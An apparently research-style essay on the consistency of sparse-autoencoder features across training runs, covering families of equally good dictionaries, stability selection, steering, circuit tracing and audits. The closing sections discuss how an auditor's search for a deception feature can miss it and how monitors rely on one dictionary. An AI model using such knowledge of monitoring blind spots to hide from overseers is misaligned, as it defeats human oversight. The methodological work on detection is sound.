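Measuring how much worse the alternatives score can help show whether the choice is arbitrary. Rotating the four vectors in the plane raises the L1 penalty if the data lie only on those directions, but leaves it unchanged if the data fill the plane evenly. The data favour one dictionary by that criterion if the scores clearly differ, but if they are equal, the choice comes from the rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar case in which a symmetry of the model swaps its two simplest explanations,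 so any preference that respects the symmetry ranks them equally.

But simplicity can mean different things. For the coloured shapes, an L1 penalty favours nine combined features because only one has to be active. Minimising the number of vectors in the dictionary favours six separate features, three for colour and three for shape. Naming one of nine combinations takes exactly as much information as naming one of three colours and one of three shapes, so the length of the description doesn't favour the larger dictionary. Either preference could make all runs agree, but the dictionary they agreed on would depend on which preference was used.

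### When a convention misleads

Conventions are useful as long as people know that they are conventions. Temperature scales let people compare measurements, even though nothing in nature requires water to freeze at 0 degrees. But it would be a mistake to conclude that 20°C is twice as warm as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, which aren't in a two-to-one ratio. One temperature is still warmer than the other on both scales, and the difference between them is real. Physicists later identified a zero that isn't arbitrary, which makes ratios meaningful on the Kelvin scale.

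A canonical dictionary can be useful in the same way, since it gives researchers a common set of labels. But claims about the model based on it are misleading if they would change under another dictionary that works equally well for the same purpose.

For example, "the model treats blue squares as a single concept" appears true with the nine-feature dictionary and false with the six-feature one. Claims about how many features the model devotes to a subject, or that it has no feature for some concept, also depend on which dictionary is used. But both dictionaries can show that the activations contain enough information to recognize a blue square. Adding the vector for "blue square" at strength 1.41 also has the same effect on the model as adding the vectors for "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each.

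Studies of circuits suggest that alternatives are sometimes interchangeable and sometimes not, so researchers have to check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits that were interchangeable in function, so a claim about what they compute would hold for any of them, but a claim that particular connections are responsible would not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. It also traced how those choices affected a statement for a regulator. A company that used one fixed analysis for such statements would give the same answer every time, and the regulator would have no sign that another reasonable analysis could have given a different one.

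## Reporting families of dictionaries and conclusions that hold across them

The company could repeat the analysis with several equally good dictionaries and tell the regulator how much the answer changes, rather than settling on one analysis. Researchers can do the same for any claim based on an SAE. They decide what counts as a good enough dictionary, train several that qualify, compute the quantity the claim depends on in each, and report its range.

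### Equally good models in statistics

Statisticians have long had this problem with prediction models. Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the five that best predict an outcome. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. In Breiman's three example equations, only one variable appears twice and the rest appear once, so each equation suggests different causes.

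Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) summarizes his argument that you therefore can't tell from a good fit which model generated the data. Breiman suggested averaging many competing models. That works for predictions, but SAE dictionaries are harder to average because many features in one run have no counterpart in the next.

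In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) ask what all good models have in common. To measure how much a model relies on a variable, they scramble the variable's values and divide the new loss by the old one. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. They then report the lowest and highest reliance among all models in a chosen class whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of a reference model. If even the lowest is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the variable.

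They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and whose formula is secret. By studying models that predict COMPAS scores fairly well, they concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the main factors in the score. So a range can support a definite conclusion even when nobody knows the right model. But they had to assume that at least one good model in their class relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

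### Which dictionaries belong to the family

The same definition works for SAEs if one fixes the type of SAE, the number of features, the sparsity and the text used for measuring the loss. With $A_{ref}$ as the best dictionary found so far, the family is

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon = \{\,A : L(A) \le L(A_{ref}) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

and for a quantity $Q$, such as the effect of removing a feature, the report gives

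$$\Big[\min_{A \in \mathcal{F}_\varepsilon} Q(A),\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{F}_\varepsilon} Q(A)\Big]$$

Nobody can list the whole family, so researchers would sample it by training with different seeds and dropping any run outside the margin. As of October 2026, no published study appears to carry out this whole procedure for SAEs. The 96 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues come closest for single features, and *Explanation Multiplicity* did something similar for circuits by varying seven analysis choices.

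Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, and the normal variation between seeds is a sensible minimum. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with about 32 active features had an explained variance of 0.90, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. A margin of 0.01 would keep nearly all such runs.

The definition of a family has to specify the type of SAE. MP-SAE reached 0.96 at the same sparsity, so if a family could include any type, an MP-SAE would be the reference and no TopK SAE would qualify. But 28% of the MP-SAE's features weren't usable, so it isn't the obvious standard even though it had the lowest error.

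Even a small margin is large compared with one rare feature's contribution to explained variance. Suppose a feature fires on 0.18% of tokens, the average for unstable features in GPT-2, and explains 2% of the variance on those tokens. It adds about 0.00004 to the overall explained variance, and a margin of 0.01 is nearly 300 times that. The full family will therefore include dictionaries without the feature, whether or not the model uses it. The extremes of the family are almost uninformative about single features, so it is more useful to report how often ordinary training finds the feature.

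Seeds are also only one source of variation. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise trying several sizes. Psychologists can handle such choices with a multiverse analysis, which Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Raw data can usually be cleaned and coded in several reasonable ways, so researchers run the same analysis on every resulting dataset. Steegen and colleagues use the effect of fertility on religiosity and political attitudes to show that a single dataset can mislead.

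Short et al. (2026) write in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. That describes SAE width well. A team could train five seeds at each of three widths and two values of $k$, 30 runs in all, and report a range for each of the six settings. If the ranges for different widths don't overlap, the claim depends on width, and a single pooled range would hide that. The team should leave out settings that nobody would defend, since a badly trained SAE can make any claim look fragile.

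### How often a feature recurs

For a single feature, the report should give its reappearance probability and the uncertainty of the estimate. The estimate should exclude the run in which the researcher found the feature, because the feature is certain to be there.

A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.75 will appear in all of five further runs 24% of the time ($0.75^5 \approx 0.24$). Finding it in all five is therefore weak evidence that nearly every run would contain it. Absence is just as hard to establish. If a feature is missing from all of $n$ further runs, the highest probability still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

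$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten runs this is 26%. The same formula in reverse gives a minimum for features that appear in every run:

| Further runs | Present in all: probability at least | Absent from all: probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Placing one feature in Gerasimov and colleagues' stable or unstable group with 95% confidence therefore requires 59 more runs, all with the same result.

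These limits apply to a feature that the researcher picked in advance. A list of every feature found in all five runs will include some that reappeared by chance. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about 6,200 features had intermediate reappearance probabilities, which averaged roughly 0.6. A feature with a probability of 0.6 has an 8% chance of appearing in all five runs, so about 500 of these would be on the list. The list would also include at least 6,600 stable features, so it would still be useful, but it wouldn't prove that any one feature is stable.

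### Stability selection

Choosing features by how often they recur resembles a method from Meinshausen and Bühlmann's *Stability Selection* (2008) for finding the few relevant variables among thousands. They draw a random half of the data, run an ordinary selection method on it and note which variables it picks. After many repetitions, they keep the variables that were picked in more than a set share of the runs.

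They tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with activity levels for 4,088 genes. They scrambled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so only those six could be relevant. The Lasso, a standard method, made three of the six stand out. When they chose its settings by cross-validation, it also selected 14 scrambled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six stood out, and a version that added randomness to the Lasso itself ranked all six above every scrambled gene.

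The method comes with a limit on mistakes. If each repetition selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average and the threshold is $\pi$ (above one half), the expected number $V$ of irrelevant variables that pass is

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\,\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 20 of 4,088 genes selected each time and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 0.12 mistakes per study, or about one in eight studies. The proof assumes that the selection method does no worse than guessing and that irrelevant variables are interchangeable, so that all are equally likely to be selected.

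The bound doesn't transfer well to SAEs. They have no fixed list of candidates, though one could use all the distinct features from many runs. Suppose there are 100,000 of these and each run selects 16,384. At a threshold of 0.95, the bound allows almost 3,000 wrong features, more than a third of the roughly 8,500 stable features in GPT-2. Wrong features also aren't interchangeable, because those that come from correlations in the data can recur across runs.

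A later variant, from *Variable selection with error control* (2011), fits SAEs better in one respect. It limits how many variables with a low selection probability are selected, without trying to define which variables are truly relevant. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so this kind of method could at most offer a guarantee about recurrence.

Stability selection also varies the data, while most SAE studies change only the starting weights. Researchers could do the same by training each SAE on a random half of the documents. A feature learned from one unusual document would then appear in at most about half of the runs, so any threshold well above 0.5 would usually exclude it.

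Meinshausen and Bühlmann also apply selection probabilities to sets of variables, by counting how often a repetition picks every variable in the set, or at least one. For a circuit of ten features, one can count the runs that contain all ten. Multiplying the features' individual probabilities would give the wrong answer if the features tend to appear together.

### Recurring subspaces

A feature without a match may still be a combination of features in the other run. In the earlier example of a plane with three vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the second SAE had vectors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The vector at 0 degrees has no match above 0.7, but it is exactly the sum of the vectors at 60 and 300 degrees. To report this, one can give the share of a feature's squared length that the best $m$ features of another run capture when they are added with non-negative weights:

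$$\rho_m(a) = 1 - \min_{|S| = m,\; c_i \ge 0} \Big\|a - \sum_{i \in S} c_i\,b_i\Big\|^2$$

Here $a$ has length 1, $S$ is a set of $m$ features $b_i$ from the other run, and the weights $c_i$ are nonnegative because an ordinary SAE's coefficients are. For the vector at 0 degrees, $\rho_1$ is 0.25 and $\rho_2$ is 1. $m$ has to be small because enough features can reproduce almost any vector. The same calculation should be run on a random vector to show what score to expect by chance. Checking that the $m$ features are active on the same inputs as the original feature would also help.

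The report can assess a whole group of features with the test of Gerasimov and colleagues, which measures how much of one run's unstable vectors lies along the main directions of another's. The result depends somewhat on which features are in the group. Features that recurred in at most 5% of runs had an effective rank of 65% of the dimensions, compared with 59% for those that recurred in at most 1%.

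Reports at this level can show that runs agree on a region of the activation space, but they are hard to interpret when the region has several hundred dimensions, because a person can't describe what it represents. They are likely to be most useful for small groups of features, such as those for years or days of the week.

### Effects measured in every run

Many claims are about what happens when someone intervenes on the model. A researcher might say that a model's refusals depend on a few features, because removing them makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. To test this across a family, the researcher needs a rule for choosing the features in each run, such as taking the five whose activity best separates harmful from harmless requests. The rule has to be the same for every run, or the researcher could choose whichever features give the expected answer.

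Suppose removal lowers the refusal rate by 34, 31, 36, 29, 33 and 12 percentage points in six runs. The average is 29, but the range of 12 to 36 is more informative, and the run with 12 is worth examining. Perhaps it spread refusal over ten features and the rule removed only five. Removal reduces refusals in all six runs, but five features may not be responsible for most refusals in every run.

The range of results across a sample of runs is usually narrower than the full range. If runs are independent draws from the same process, the next run's result falls outside the range of $n$ earlier runs with probability $2/(n+1)$, which is 29% after six runs and 5% after 39.

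Agreement between dictionaries can't replace this test. Nelson and colleagues note that codes can differ even where dictionaries look fairly stable. Two runs could therefore share a nearly identical vector and still give different results when someone removes it.

### Low agreement doesn't prove equal validity

*PhysSAE* describes SAEs trained with different seeds as "different but equally valid" decompositions. The study trains three SAEs on each of 18 small networks that solve physics equations. Each SAE has 512 features for 128-dimensional activations. Matched similarity between seeds averages 0.35, and only 1% to 2% of features have a match above 0.7.

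Unrelated dictionaries of this size would score about 0.27, or about 0.35 if the activations spanned only 75 of the 128 dimensions. The activations plausibly span fewer than 128, because the networks' only inputs are a position and a time. So apart from the five to ten features per dictionary that match well, these SAEs may agree no more than random ones would.

Short training could explain this just as well as equal validity could. Each SAE trains on 16,000 points for 600 epochs in batches of 8,192, or about 1,200 updates. That may be enough because the data are much simpler than text, but *PhysSAE* doesn't report agreement scores during training, which would settle the question.

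There is good reason to expect several solutions here, because the SAEs use between 77 and 141 features per point. Twice even the lower number is more than 128, so the spark condition fails and the uniqueness theorem can't apply. This makes equally good dictionaries possible, but showing that these three are equally good would require the reconstruction error and the main result for each.

The main result concerns how concentrated a feature's effect is. *PhysSAE* removes the feature that best matches a physical quantity, then measures what share of the space-time grid contains 80% of the change in the network's output. For the heat equation, the share is 17%, compared with 70% for principal components. The published procedure calculates this share only for the first of the three SAEs.

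The paper argues that the concentration is stable even though the features aren't, but its evidence comes from retraining the physics networks, which doesn't test different SAEs on the same network. It also reports a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of six equations, while the spreads printed beside the averages range from 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between physical quantities. The other two SAEs already exist and the whole study took 1.2 hours on one graphics card, so repeating the test on them would take little compute. If the effect were just as concentrated in those SAEs, the central claim would be much stronger.

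### One dictionary from many runs

Users who need a single dictionary can use the family to choose one. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs from the most recurrent features of several runs, which is a middle course between accepting whatever one seed gives and adding a term to the loss to make runs agree. Even four runs gave them a pool from which they could pick mostly recurrent features. Only about 2 million tokens of tuning brought the explained variance close to an ordinary SAE's.

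They compared the two on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, where higher is better:

| Test | Ordinary TopK SAE | SAE from recurrent features |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a concept from one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its explanation | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading correlation with 20 features | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Affecting one concept and no others with 20 features | 0.107 | 0.090 |

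The first two scores improve slightly and the last two get slightly worse. Without a measure of how much these scores vary between ordinary runs, we can't tell which differences are real. Still, the gain in stability evidently didn't ruin the dictionary for practical tasks.

Changing the loss was less successful. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to directions in which activations vary little, instability fell, but explained variance also fell substantially. They point out that pooling avoids this drop only because it draws on several runs, and that they haven't shown that a single training run could do the same.

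Recurrence may also matter less to reconstruction than the comparison with the least recurrent features suggests. Those features did worse than even an SAE trained from random weights on equally few tokens, but features drawn at random from the pool came close to the ordinary SAE. Many different selections from the pool are therefore nearly as good, as one would expect if the family of dictionaries is large.

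An SAE built this way would be a sensible shared reference for labels. It is less suitable for concluding that a model lacks a concept, because the selection leaves out features that few runs find.

### Cost, coverage and shared errors

The obvious objection to this approach is the compute it requires. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) describes the 100 repetitions that Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose as enough in most cases, but few teams would train 100 SAEs on a large model. The number of runs can depend on the claim. Five or ten will often reveal that an ablation result is fragile, while supporting a claim that a feature almost never recurs takes 59 runs.

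A single run of the language model can also supply activations to all the SAEs, so only the SAE training has to be repeated. At the speed Choi and colleagues measured for TopK on Pythia-160M, 59 runs of 500 million tokens would take less than nine hours on one H100. For the largest models, even five runs may be too many, and researchers should then report that the result comes from one dictionary.

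A more serious problem is that seeds only sample dictionaries that training tends to reach. Other dictionaries with the same loss might contradict the claim and never turn up. Fisher and colleagues calculate the true extremes for simpler models, but say this remains an open problem for neural networks. A few seeds also don't cover everything that training can reach, since many orphans remained after nine runs by Paulo and Belrose.

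One can look for counterexamples on purpose by adding the quantity in question to the loss:

$$L(A) + \lambda\,Q(A)$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes training toward a dictionary in which the claimed effect is small, and a negative $\lambda$ toward one in which it is large. If a dictionary with a small effect stays within the margin, it disproves the claim that the effect is large in every good dictionary. A failed search for one is weaker evidence for the claim, because a better search might succeed.

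Neither approach helps with errors that all good dictionaries share. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives several conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, including that no feature is active only when another is. Absorption, as in the earlier example of "snake" and words that begin with S, is therefore a property of the best dictionaries, and a family chosen for low loss will tend to share it. Adding SAEs trained with other losses would help only if those losses don't impose the same condition.

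Dorrell also found that real SAEs meet these conditions on the data they were trained on, but violate them more often as the test data become less similar to the training data. So a family that looks uniform on ordinary web text may not be uniform on the texts an investigator cares about. It would be safer to measure both the loss and the claimed effect on those texts.

The last objection is that ranges are harder to use than single numbers. A system that monitors a model in real time may have to run one dictionary with one threshold. Its developers can still use the family beforehand, for example to check whether the alarm works with every dictionary they trained or only half of them. A result across a family can also be stated briefly, as in "removing these features lowered refusals by at least 12 points in all six runs".

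## Whether the uses of a dictionary need consistent features

Extra runs take compute, so they are worth training only if a different set of features could change the result. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for applications such as steering and oversight, and Song and colleagues say that much existing work assumes stable features without checking. But some uses of a dictionary need far less consistency than others. For each use, we can ask what a researcher would lose if another seed had produced different features.

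### Recognizing a known concept

One fixed dictionary is enough for a developer who wants to flag medical text and has labelled examples, because they can check the result directly against the labels. They pick the feature that best separates medical text from the rest, then measure its accuracy on new examples. Another run might give them a different feature, but that would matter only if it were less accurate.

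Nelson and colleagues tested their four SAE designs for Pythia-160M on SAEBench. This table puts the results next to the agreement between runs. As before, each row includes the changes in the rows above it:

| SAE | Matched similarity | Overlap in active features | Prediction loss | Recognizing a concept | Removing a misleading correlation | Affecting one concept and no others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
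| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| + signed features | 0.873 | 0.631 | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| + regularizer | 0.858 | 0.526 | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

Prediction loss is the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction, so lower is better. For the three tests on the right, higher is better.

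Accuracy at recognizing a concept hardly changes across designs, although the overlap in active features ranges from 0.375 to 0.631. Scores on the test with misleading correlations vary more, but they don't rise or fall steadily with consistency. TopK scores best on that test despite being the second least consistent design, and the five-step encoder, the least consistent, scores worst. The most consistent design, with signed features only, comes third on that test and last on the test beside it.

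Nelson and colleagues suggest that removing correlations may favour TopK because the test sets coefficients to zero. In a TopK SAE, zero clearly means that a concept is absent, but a signed feature can go below zero. Results from four designs on one small model, without error bars, can't rule out a modest link between consistency and usefulness, but they do show that a more consistent SAE can be worse at a practical task.

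For a known concept, the developer may not need an SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* cites a large study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in which classifiers built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over strong classifiers built on the raw activations.

### Good scores from different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested how much data an SAE needs and found that benchmark scores settle with much less data than the features do. They trained four types of SAE (L1 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on Pythia-160M, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-8B. The reference runs used 500 million activation tokens, and the reduced runs used a random 1%, 5% or 10% of them (5, 25 or 50 million).

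These are the scores for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2 2B with 16,384 features and $k = 80$:

| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Recognizing a concept from one feature | Explanation score | Removing a misleading correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 0.815 | 0.352 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.833 | 0.366 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 0.835 | 0.356 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.354 |

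Loss recovered is 1 if the reconstruction fully preserves the model's predictions and 0 if it is no better than replacing the activations with zeros. With 1% of the data, the SAE already reaches 0.979. The other scores go up and down without a clear trend. Scores for removing a model's knowledge of a subject vary most across budgets and settings.

Ghosh and colleagues then compared the features with those of the 500-million-token run, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. The shares of matched features were:

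| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | L1 penalty | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 penalty | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | L1 penalty | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Two SAEs can have almost the same scores even if most of their features don't match. The smaller dictionaries were still related to the reference. At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK features on Gemma-2 2B had an average cosine of 0.454 with their partners, and matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of them. But partners can differ in meaning. In one pair from the L1 SAEs, with a cosine of about 0.5, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

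These percentages are hard to compare with those from studies of seeds because the runs differ in the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compare every reduced run with one reference, so it isn't clear how many features two full runs would share. If two full runs shared only 42%, as Paulo and Belrose's SAEs did on Pythia-160M, then 29% would be most of the overlap to expect.

The runs also probably started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 features in each dictionary, this would almost never happen by chance. Runs with independent seeds might therefore match even less.

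The length of training is unclear too. Ghosh and colleagues say that all budgets had the same number of training steps, but that each run used every selected activation only once. With their batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If the reduced runs were that short, their features may differ because training had barely begun.

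Their theorem doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that there is one best dictionary and that training finds it. It states that reduced and full runs reach the same features as the data grow without limit.

Data could still make a difference even when benchmark scores are similar. At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2 2B had significantly worse reconstruction and significantly lower explanation scores than the reference. The tests compared only four BatchTopK settings, so they could easily miss real differences in the other scores.

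One score, for avoiding absorption, got worse as more training brought the features closer to the reference. Across the 12 settings with an L1 penalty on Gemma-2 2B, it was 0.098 lower at 500 million tokens than at 5 million. The reference itself had more absorption, which fits Dorrell's result that absorption is a property of optimal dictionaries.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activations as far as possible from those already selected. This gave better explanation scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. Sparsity may explain part of both effects. With BatchTopK at $k = 80$ and 5 million tokens, SAEs trained this way had about 51 active features per token when tested, compared with 80 for random selection. Sparser SAEs generally had higher explanation scores in the same study.

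They advise choosing the amount of data according to the use, and checking for recurring features only when one wants to study individual features. That is sensible for someone who needs a good reconstruction or a classifier, and it could let them use 90% less training data.

### Steering and removing features

For steering, one fixed dictionary is enough, since a team can keep using a vector that it has tested. How the team chooses the feature matters more. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output, and selects steering features by their effect on the output. A team can use this method with any dictionary it has.

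Agreement between seeds also doesn't guarantee that a vector works on every prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the effect of steering varied with the prompt and sometimes reversed. The team therefore has to test its vector on the kinds of prompts it will use.

More consistent dictionaries might still contain better steering vectors. The main evidence is from *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, which tests an L2 weight penalty. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of strictly matched features from under 2% to about 35% of those still alive. The steering test used 300 live features from an SAE with the penalty and 300 from one without it. Each was added to the model's activations on three prompts, and a language model judged whether the output had moved towards the feature's explanation.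 Steering succeeded 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it.

However, the 13.0% leaves out 115 of the 300 features from the SAE with the penalty, because they had no valid explanation. If we count them as failures, the rate falls to 8.0% (72 of 900 attempts), and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because someone who looks for steering vectors by reading explanations can't use an unexplained feature.

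The penalty also left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. Multiplying the feature counts by the success rates gives about 140 features that work on a given prompt with the penalty and about 1,040 without it. The more consistent dictionary has a higher success rate but far fewer vectors to choose from. The researchers suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar features, but they did not test this. If they are right, the gain in agreement would come mostly from using a smaller dictionary.

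The effect of removing a feature depends on its coefficient as well as its vector. On every token, the researcher subtracts the vector multiplied by the coefficient, so removing two features with the same vector has different effects if they fire on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often removal has the same effect in another run. This seems to be the closest test so far of whether an intervention's effect replicates across seeds, although it uses the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP.

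Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, took 128 features from each SAE and paired each feature with its match in the other four. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared the changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the image model's output. A pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over the test images. For example, a match whose removal has the same effect at half the size just passes. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder vectors stayed random, so the passes aren't accidents.

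Running the rest of the model for every removal is slow, so Li also looked for a way to predict the result from the edited layer alone. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two decoder vectors, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' coefficients over all tokens, and $r$ the size of the second feature's coefficients relative to the first's. At the edited layer, the same error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

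After scoring the main comparisons, Li added a rule that predicts a pass whenever this value is at most 0.25. On the first set of test images, the rule was wrong for at most 1.3% of the pairs in each setting.

The formula shows that the usual cutoff guarantees little. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so it can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least about 0.87. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, about twice the limit, even if they always fire together. Li also kept the decoder vectors of an SAE and shuffled its encoder entries, so that every pair had a cosine of 1, but none of the removals passed.

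Li tested only image models, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models, but the distinction between adding and removing should. Someone who only wants to edit a model can use a removal tested in one dictionary. Anyone claiming that the model depends on the concept should repeat the removal in a family of dictionaries, as the previous section described, because finding a matching vector isn't enough.

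### Comparing models and checkpoints

The simplest way to see how fine-tuning changed a model is to apply the same dictionary to both versions and check which features became stronger or weaker. This doesn't require agreement between runs. But a dictionary trained on the original model may have no feature for something that only the fine-tuned version represents. A higher reconstruction error would suggest that something is missing without showing what it is.

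Training a separate dictionary on each version can reveal new features, but like feature stitching, it needs several runs on the same model as a baseline. For example, if two runs on the original model share 42% of their features and runs on different versions share 38%, fine-tuning explains at most a small part of the mismatch.

The SAEs should also be trained on the same amount of data. On Gemma-2 2B, 71% of the features in the BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens had no strict match in the SAE trained on 500 million, though the language model was the same. A developer who compared an old SAE with a new one trained on less data could mistake the effect of using less data for an effect of fine-tuning.

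Another option is to train one SAE on both models, as Thasarathan and colleagues did for several vision models. Li points out that their shared code aligns the concepts by construction. This makes the models easy to compare, but the alignment isn't evidence that they found the same concepts independently. If the developer reports that one model has a concept the other lacks, the developer should confirm it with a second joint run.

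### Tracing circuits

Circuit claims range from predictions about particular features to accounts of how a model reaches an answer. Anyone with a copy of the dictionary can check a claim that removing two of its features makes the model fail at subtraction, so that claim needs only the one dictionary. A claim that the model first computes the sum and then adjusts it needs more support, because another dictionary might divide the computation into different steps.

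Two SAEs could give different candidate mechanisms that both describe the same computation accurately. With the coloured shapes from earlier, one circuit could pass through a single feature for "blue square" and another through separate features for "blue" and "square". Nelson and colleagues' argument that, if two SAEs give different mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct" is therefore too strong.

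Two circuits conflict if they predict different results for the same change to the activations. A researcher can test for this by making a change suggested by one dictionary's circuit and checking whether circuits from other dictionaries predict the result. If all of them do, the claim doesn't depend on how one run divided the activations. Requiring the same features in every run would reject circuits that differ only in description. It could also accept circuits whose vectors are similar but have different effects when removed, as Li's results show for single features.

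Circuit tracing needs several dictionaries to support a claim about the model's mechanism. The dictionaries would be easier to compare if training runs agreed, but the claim can hold even if they don't.

### Claiming that a model represents something

How much evidence it takes to show that a model represents a concept depends on what "represents" means. If it only means that the activations contain information about the concept, one feature from one dictionary can be enough. The researcher needs to show that the feature detects the concept in new examples, but not that another run would find the same feature.

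Researchers often use a dictionary to claim discoveries. They browse it, find an unexpected feature and announce that the model has a concept of, say, flattery that is about to fail. They chose the feature because it was in the dictionary, so they need to know whether it would appear again in another run. That requires agreement between runs with independent seeds, measured for that feature.

Benchmark scores can't replace this. SAEBench's test for recognizing concepts uses a list of concepts that researchers wrote in advance, so it measures how well an SAE finds what people already knew to look for. Explanation scores can be high even for orphans, the features with no good match in another run. Both scores are usually averages, so they don't evaluate the single feature that a discovery concerns.

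Suppose two researchers study Gemma-2 2B with BatchTopK SAEs, the first using one trained on 50 million tokens and the second using one trained on 500 million. The first researcher lists 20 surprising features. If surprising features match as often as others, the results of Ghosh and colleagues imply that the second researcher would find strict matches for about six of them, even though the two dictionaries have similar scores. The other 14 may still reflect something real in the model, but the scores don't help to tell which ones do.

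Recurrence isn't sufficient either, since every run can learn the same mixture of concepts. A researcher who claims that the model uses a concept should also test whether changing it alters the model's behaviour as expected.

### Claiming that a model does not represent something

An auditor's claim that a model has no feature for deceiving its users is the hardest to support, because the concept could be missing from the dictionary but present in the model. Paulo and Belrose warn against treating an SAE's features as an "exhaustive and universal list" of those the model uses.

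High agreement between runs is little assurance that their dictionaries are complete, because all the runs can miss the same concept. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about five times in a run of 5 million tokens. That is probably too few to learn a feature for it, and other independent runs of that length would mostly miss it too. The concept appears about 500 times in a run of 500 million tokens, but the two runs' benchmark scores could be nearly equal, since a concept this rare hardly affects them.

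Methods that raise agreement can make an auditor's search less complete. An SAE that keeps 1,699 of its 16,384 features has fewer left to represent rare concepts. To avoid missing such concepts, an auditor should search every feature that any run found, including those found in only one run.

To support this claim, the auditor therefore needs at least a family of dictionaries, which should include different widths and long training runs. If the auditor can write examples of the behaviour, they should also train a classifier on the raw activations. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence of absence than a missing feature, because the classifier doesn't depend on how any SAE divided the activations. Without examples, the auditor can only report how many runs they searched, how much text each run was trained on, and that none of the features they examined seemed to represent deception.
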